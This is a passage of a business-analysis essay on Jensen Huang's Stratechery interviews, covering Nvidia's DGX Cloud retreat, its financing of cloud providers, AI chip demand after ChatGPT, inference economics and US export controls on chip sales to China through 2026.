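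This seems to have been at least partly true, because Amazon did join. In his summary of Amazon's cloud conference at the end of 2023, listed in Stratechery's *Nvidia*, Thompson says that Nvidia had pushed DGX Cloud onto every major cloud provider.

Huang said DGX Cloud was for companies that were building something unusual and important to them, such as drug discovery software or their own large language model, and wanted Nvidia's engineers to keep improving it. He thought a company making a spell checker should use another service. Thompson had assumed the customers would be companies new to generative AI with no experts of their own. Huang said those companies "ought to just use one of the clouds", and when Thompson asked "Not your cloud?" he confirmed it.

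That left a fairly small market. A company with enough experts to build its own language model can often manage with ordinary rented GPUs, and Huang advised companies without those experts to go to Amazon or Microsoft. DGX Cloud needed customers who were skilled enough to attempt something difficult but still wanted to pay extra for help.

### The fifth cloud provider

Huang told Thompson in the same interview that Nvidia was not trying to be, and should not be, "the world's fifth cloud service provider", presumably counting Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle as the first four. He guessed that 80 percent of the world should go directly to one of Nvidia's cloud partners. Yet he had also called DGX Cloud the "largest, most significant business model extension we've ever had".

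Nvidia did not become the fifth cloud provider, but it may have tried harder than Huang admitted. In September 2025, it decided to keep DGX Cloud mainly for its own researchers, who use it to design chips and develop AI models, according to Investing.com's *Nvidia scales back DGX Cloud business, shifts focus to internal use* (2025). Gardizy and Ma's *Nvidia Restructures Cloud Team After Retreating From AWS Competition*, in The Information, reports that Nvidia reorganized the cloud team that December and reassigned its head, and that Huang had earlier shared a vision of a service that could rival Amazon's. The article relies on unnamed insiders and an internal memo, but it fits the "business model extension" better than Huang's modest remark does.

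Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly backs away from its effort* gives several reasons for the retreat. DGX Cloud was expensive compared with ordinary rented GPUs, it didn't always work well with the cloud providers' other tools, and customers had to deal with two companies for support. The providers were also cutting their own prices. Nvidia has since rented back 18,000 of its GPUs for $1.5 billion over four years, or about $2.40 per GPU per hour. The chips and order size differ, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that the launch price of $6.30 would have been hard to justify.

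Nvidia also had little to gain from annoying the cloud providers, because DGX Cloud could not plausibly have earned enough to make up for losing one of their large orders. In the quarter to July 2026, the largest cloud companies bought $48.7 billion of Nvidia's data-center products, more than half the total. In August 2026, Nvidia announced that Amazon would deploy another 2 million GPUs over about two years (NVIDIA, 2026).

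No published figures directly test Huang's guess of 80 percent. The guess rested on a sound idea, that only a minority of users need Nvidia's engineers. But those users don't have to rent their computers from Nvidia too. AI laboratories get a great deal of help from Nvidia while running their models in other companies' data centers, so if that help was DGX Cloud's main attraction, customers could get it without the service.

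In March 2026 Huang told Stratechery that "we're not a service provider", and when Thompson asked whether that would always be so, he said it would. He also said that Nvidia hadn't wanted Groq's cloud service when it made its deal with the start-up. But that autumn Nvidia's home page, *World Leader in AI Computing* (2026), still listed DGX Cloud among its cloud services.

When Patel asked why Nvidia didn't use its cash to become a big cloud provider, Huang repeated his 2022 rule, now phrased as doing "as much as needed, as little as possible". He said the world has lots of clouds, and if Nvidia didn't build one, somebody else would. But he also said that CoreWeave, which rents out Nvidia's GPUs, would not exist without Nvidia's support, and that Nscale and Nebius would not be where they are. These statements are hard to reconcile, because some of these companies entered the market only because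 Nvidia helped fund them.

Patel cited reports that Nvidia had invested $2 billion in CoreWeave and guaranteed up to $6.3 billion more. Huang answered that such companies need their own plan and expertise, that Nvidia only helps them get started, and that it doesn't want to be in the financing business. The sums have since grown. GfxSpeak's *Nvidia reports Q2’26–FY’27 earnings* lists $29 billion of agreements to rent cloud computing. Jon Peddie Research reported that Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, told investors this computing was for Nvidia's own research and development. The GfxSpeak article also lists credit support for AI data centers, including up to $105 billion for one OpenAI campus in Ohio. Nvidia has avoided running a large-scale public cloud, but it would share the losses if the companies that run such clouds, or their biggest tenants, could not pay.

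## ChatGPT, the demand for AI chips and the limits on sales to China

Nvidia can commit that much money because demand for its chips has risen far beyond what Huang expected in 2022. When he first spoke to Thompson, he already believed that every company would use AI, but he mostly had a different kind of AI in mind.

### What Huang expected before ChatGPT

In March 2022 Huang told Stratechery that people could now manufacture intelligence, "the single most valuable commodity the world's ever known". A company would feed its data into a data center, which he called an AI factory, and get back software that makes predictions. He defined intelligence as recognizing patterns and relationships, reasoning about them, and then predicting something or planning an action, and said it has "nothing to do with general intelligence".

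His main example was the recommender system, the software that chooses what a person sees online. He said the internet holds a trillion things and a phone can show only a few of them, so software has to predict which ones the user wants. He expected similar software to recommend investments, medical treatments and vacations. The boom, however, came from models that write new text and code rather than choose among things that already exist.

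Huang also said that neural networks were "doubling every six months", compared with every two years under Moore's law. He didn't say what was doubling, but he most likely meant the computation used for training. A month earlier, Jaime Sevilla and colleagues had estimated in *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (2022) that training computation had doubled about every six months since the early 2010s. Ten years at that rate is 20 doublings, or about a million-fold increase, so Huang may have been restating the million-fold speedup from his keynote.

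Huang's predictions in September 2022 were closer to what happened. He told Stratechery that a shortage of programmers limits what computers can do for society more than the cost of computers does. Few people can write C++, he said, but almost everybody can show someone how to do a task, and AI learns from examples. Large language models went further because they could learn jobs nobody had designed them for. A few institutions could train such a model, and everyone else could adapt it.

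He gave the example of a rare cancer that an image-recognition program can't learn to spot because there are too few scans. But doctors have described the disease in their notes, so a model trained on those descriptions might generate realistic images that the program could learn from.

Huang thought language models would let Nvidia go into almost any company and automate something important, and he wanted partners such as Deloitte to help it reach up to 250,000 companies. "Chatbots are fine, typing into text boxes are fine," he said, but he found a virtual avatar much more engaging. OpenAI released ChatGPT about ten weeks later.

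### What surprised him

Huang thought OpenAI's earlier models, including GPT-3 and InstructGPT, were spectacular. In March 2023 he told Thompson that both ChatGPT's abilities and the public response had surprised him. Within about sixty days, he said, every cloud and software company was asking what ChatGPT meant for it, and investors were funding hundreds of start-ups. Executives who had enjoyed his keynotes but not acted on them now called to say they finally understood.

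Huang's surprise at the response to ChatGPT is the easier part to believe. He had good reason to expect a capable chatbot, because InstructGPT used much the same training method and Nvidia had already given Hopper special circuits for models of this kind. But Nvidia had written down data-center products just before the boom, which it would hardly have done if it had foreseen the orders.

Huang also thought ChatGPT had made one of his older arguments easier to follow. He argued that a model that can learn human language can learn the "language" of anything with structure, such as proteins or chemicals. He said the physical world has structure too. For example, seeing Thompson from the front gave him a fair idea of what Thompson looked like from the back.

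### A new computing platform

"We are at the iPhone moment of AI," Huang said in his GTC keynote that week. He didn't use the phrase in his answers to Thompson, but he did explain why he thought language models were a new computing platform, like the PC or the smartphone. He used three tests:

- **How people program it.** They describe what they want in ordinary language.
- **What it runs.** It makes new kinds of applications possible.
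- **Whom it reaches.** Workstations reached hundreds of thousands of people and phones reached billions. Anyone who can write a request can use a language model.

Huang estimated that there were several hundred PC applications, up to 500,000 websites "that matter" and five million apps in app stores. He predicted hundreds of millions of applications for language models because people would write their own.

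These numbers aren't comparable, since he counted only the important websites but apparently every phone app. The forecast also depends heavily on what counts as an application. If a saved set of instructions for drafting a weekly report counts, the forecast would come true once a few hundred million users had each written one. It is much bolder if an application must be something other people install and rely on, because somebody has to test and maintain it.

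His points about programming and reach hold up better. They don't guarantee Nvidia's position, though. Intel dominated PCs and largely missed out on phones.

### Training, inference and the shortage

Huang said demand had jumped for two reasons. Almost every major cloud provider was already developing large language models and now wanted bigger ones sooner, which increased demand for training. Microsoft and Google were also adding generative AI to office software and web browsers with enormous numbers of users, which increased demand for inference.

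Inference, or running a trained model, can quickly use as much computation as training did. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six calculations per parameter (one of the model's internal numbers) for every token, or word fragment, in the training text. Inference takes about two per parameter for every token the model reads or writes. A model trained on 300 billion tokens, roughly GPT-3's total, therefore uses as much computation for inference as for training once it has processed 900 billion tokens. If 100 million people each use 1,000 tokens a day, that takes nine days.

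Huang also mentioned the smaller models that companies had to train to support their main one, including models for "alignment and guard railing". Alignment means getting a model to behave as its makers intend, and guard rails are limits on what it will produce. He brought up these models only as more work that needed GPUs, and did not discuss the risks they are meant to reduce.

Inference jobs vary widely. A chatbot has to produce each token quickly because somebody is waiting, while video editing requires a different type of GPU. Nvidia therefore launched four inference products at the March 2023 GTC: one for video, one for images and 3D graphics, one for large language models, and one for models that look things up in databases. Thompson asked whether the rapid growth in inference had sped up their development. Huang replied that the core technology already existed and that turning it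 into products had taken about six months. If that figure is right, Nvidia started around September 2022, before ChatGPT came out.

Nvidia couldn't meet the new demand right away, because its data-center systems need more than chips. Huang described everything required to set one up as "critical path", meaning that any late item delays the whole project. If the chips take four months to arrive, the networking six and the building twelve, the computer can't start until month twelve, even if the supply of chips doubles.

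TSMC was building a chip factory in Arizona at the time. Huang accepted that its chips would cost more, but he thought a more resilient supply chain was worth the extra money. The factory opened too late to help with the 2023 shortage.

### Language models on phones

Thompson asked whether people would run generative AI on their own devices instead of in data centers. Some people were already running Stable Diffusion, an image generator, and Meta's LLaMA language model on PCs. Huang said the largest language models needed a computer costing a couple of hundred thousand dollars, but smaller versions would perform well on phones in "no more than ten years". He compared this to OpenGL, a standard for 3D graphics that once required a workstation costing at least $100,000 and now runs on phones.

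About a year later, in April 2024, Microsoft reported that Phi-3-mini, a model with 3.8 billion parameters, could run on an iPhone and rivaled GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, on standard tests. Stored at half a byte per parameter, Phi-3-mini needs about 1.9 gigabytes of memory, compared with 350 gigabytes for a model with 175 billion parameters stored at two bytes each.

Huang's comparison with OpenGL was therefore a little misleading. Graphics reached phones mainly because chips improved, while language models reached them quickly because researchers learned to make small models much better. He was right that phones would still rely on larger models in the cloud for harder requests. He also expected existing makers of phones and similar devices to benefit from local inference, and did not suggest that Nvidia would supply the chips.

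### Export limits as an engineering problem

In August 2022 the US government told Nvidia that it needed a license to sell the A100 and H100 to China. The requirement also covered any future chip that roughly matched the A100 in both peak performance and the speed of its connections to other chips. SiliconANGLE (2022) reported that the requirement could affect up to $400 million of Nvidia's sales that quarter, about 7 percent of its $5.9 billion forecast.

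Three weeks later Huang told Stratechery that the restrictions were "an envelope that we can work with". Most Chinese customers could use other Nvidia chips, many of which fit the same sockets, and the rest could apply for licenses. He thought the government wanted to see how customers used the most powerful chips, not to keep those chips out of China. Thompson worried that the rules would give an entire country a strong incentive to stop using CUDA, but Huang didn't address that.

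The Commerce Department published a broader rule in October 2022. According to the law firm Fenwick, it covered chips that could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more and had a computation score above 4,800. The score is the number of trillions of operations a chip can do per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. The A100 can do 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so it scores 312 × 16 = 4,992.

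A chip needed a license only if it reached both thresholds, so Nvidia could avoid the requirement by bringing one figure below its threshold. It made the A800, which is essentially an A100 with its connections slowed to 400 gigabytes a second, as The Express Tribune reported. The H800 was the corresponding version of the H100. Huang told Thompson that Nvidia had "physically fused" these chips, permanently disabling some of their capability, and that they ran the same software as the originals, but more slowly.

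Slower connections matter most in large clusters. During training, each chip does its share of the calculations and then exchanges results with the others before the next step. Suppose one step requires 10,000 milliseconds of calculation on a single chip, and the exchange takes 10 milliseconds with the fast connections and 15 with the slow ones:

| Chips | Step time, fast connections | Step time, slow connections | Extra time |
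|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,010 ms | 1,015 ms | 0.5 percent |
| 1,000 | 20 ms | 25 ms | 25 percent |

Adding chips shortens the calculation but not the exchange of data between them, so the exchange takes up a growing share of each step. Huang made the same point when he said that a cluster of 1,000 processors would "plateau earlier" with slower connections.

Engineers can avoid some of the delay by having chips calculate while they exchange data. The Chinese laboratory DeepSeek did this when it trained its V3 model on about 2,000 H800s. The limit on connection speed was therefore a fairly weak obstacle to training large models.

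### How the envelope shrank

The US government reached a similar conclusion in October 2023. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls for the Commerce Department, believed that chips such as the A800 offered "nearly comparable" ability to train AI models, according to CSET, a research center at Georgetown University. BIS announced in *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors* (2023) that it was dropping connection speed as a test. A score of 4,800 was now enough to restrict a data-center chip. BIS also restricted chips scoring as little as 1,600 if they packed enough computing power into each square millimeter, to prevent customers from getting around the limit by buying more of a smaller advanced chip. DigiTimes listed both the A800 and H800 among the chips affected.

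Nvidia responded with the H20, which scores about 2,370, just under the 2,400 at which the lighter licensing requirements began for a chip of its density. The H20 calculates much more slowly than the H100 but has very fast memory, which makes it better suited to inference than training. But the Institute for Progress, a think tank, argued in April 2025 that Tencent had installed H20s in a facility used to train a large model. That month the US government began requiring licenses for the H20, and Nvidia expected a $5.5 billion charge, according to Fidelity's *Nvidia faces $5.5 billion charge as US restricts chip sales to China*.

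The government reversed course three months later, as *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China* (Becher) explained. President Trump offered to allow sales in exchange for 15 percent of the proceeds. But according to *Nvidia still isn’t sure if it can sell chips to China* (Gordon, 2025), the company still didn't know in August 2025 whether it could sell to China, a market Huang valued at $50 billion.

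In January 2026 Washington began considering licenses for the H200, a more powerful Hopper chip that Nvidia had not slowed down for China. It approved sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips in six months (Deccan Chronicle, *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months*, 2026). Few reached Chinese customers at first, and in July a US official called exports so far "trivial" (Quaggin, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*, 2026). Nvidia had shipped its first H200s to China by late August but still forecast no data-center revenue there (Stan, *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China, but expects no data-centre revenue*, 2026).

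By then Beijing was a major obstacle, restricting imports of the H200 to reduce China's dependence on American technology, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products to China in the quarter to October 2026, then stopped shipping them without explanation. About 600,000 H200s were reportedly in storage in Hong Kong, awaiting China's permission. $2.4 billion for 600,000 chips would be $4,000 each, far below the price of an H200, so either Nvidia had not yet counted most of those chips as sales or the reported number is too high.

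The limits on chip sales to China, which Huang called an "envelope", lasted about a year. He treated them as a fixed specification, but the U.S. government wanted to stop China from training the most advanced models, so it was likely to write a new rule if a chip met the specification and was still good at training. Thompson's concern about CUDA now looks well founded, although China might have tried to become self-sufficient anyway.

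In November 2026 BIS (2026) also moved to restrict the renting of chips, announcing a rule on remote access through data centers in other countries. Exporters need a license if they know that a data center will provide companies based in China or certain other countries with more than a set amount of computing power, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The threshold is a combined score of 12 million, or roughly 760 H100s.

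Huang had resigned the week before. According to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026), he was facing scrutiny over his ties to a Chinese executive who used to lead Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents computing power to Chinese firms. US authorities are investigating whether Megaspeed illegally diverted Nvidia chips to China. Nvidia had put the company on its "no sell" list in June 2025.

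### Nvidia's results since the interviews

The surge in demand that Huang described in March 2023 showed in Nvidia's forecast two months later. On May 24 the company predicted revenue of about $11 billion for the quarter to July, 53 percent more than the $7.19 billion it had just reported. Revenue for that quarter came to $13.51 billion.

In the quarter to October 2026, Nvidia reported revenue of $115.8 billion, including $107.6 billion from data centers. Data-center revenue was about 30 times what it had been in the last quarter before the third interview, having doubled roughly every nine months for nearly four years. Net income was $65.3 billion, about 100 times what Nvidia earned in the bad summer quarter of 2022. Licensed Hopper sales to China made up about 2 percent of data-center revenue, and Nvidia's forecast for the following quarter included none.
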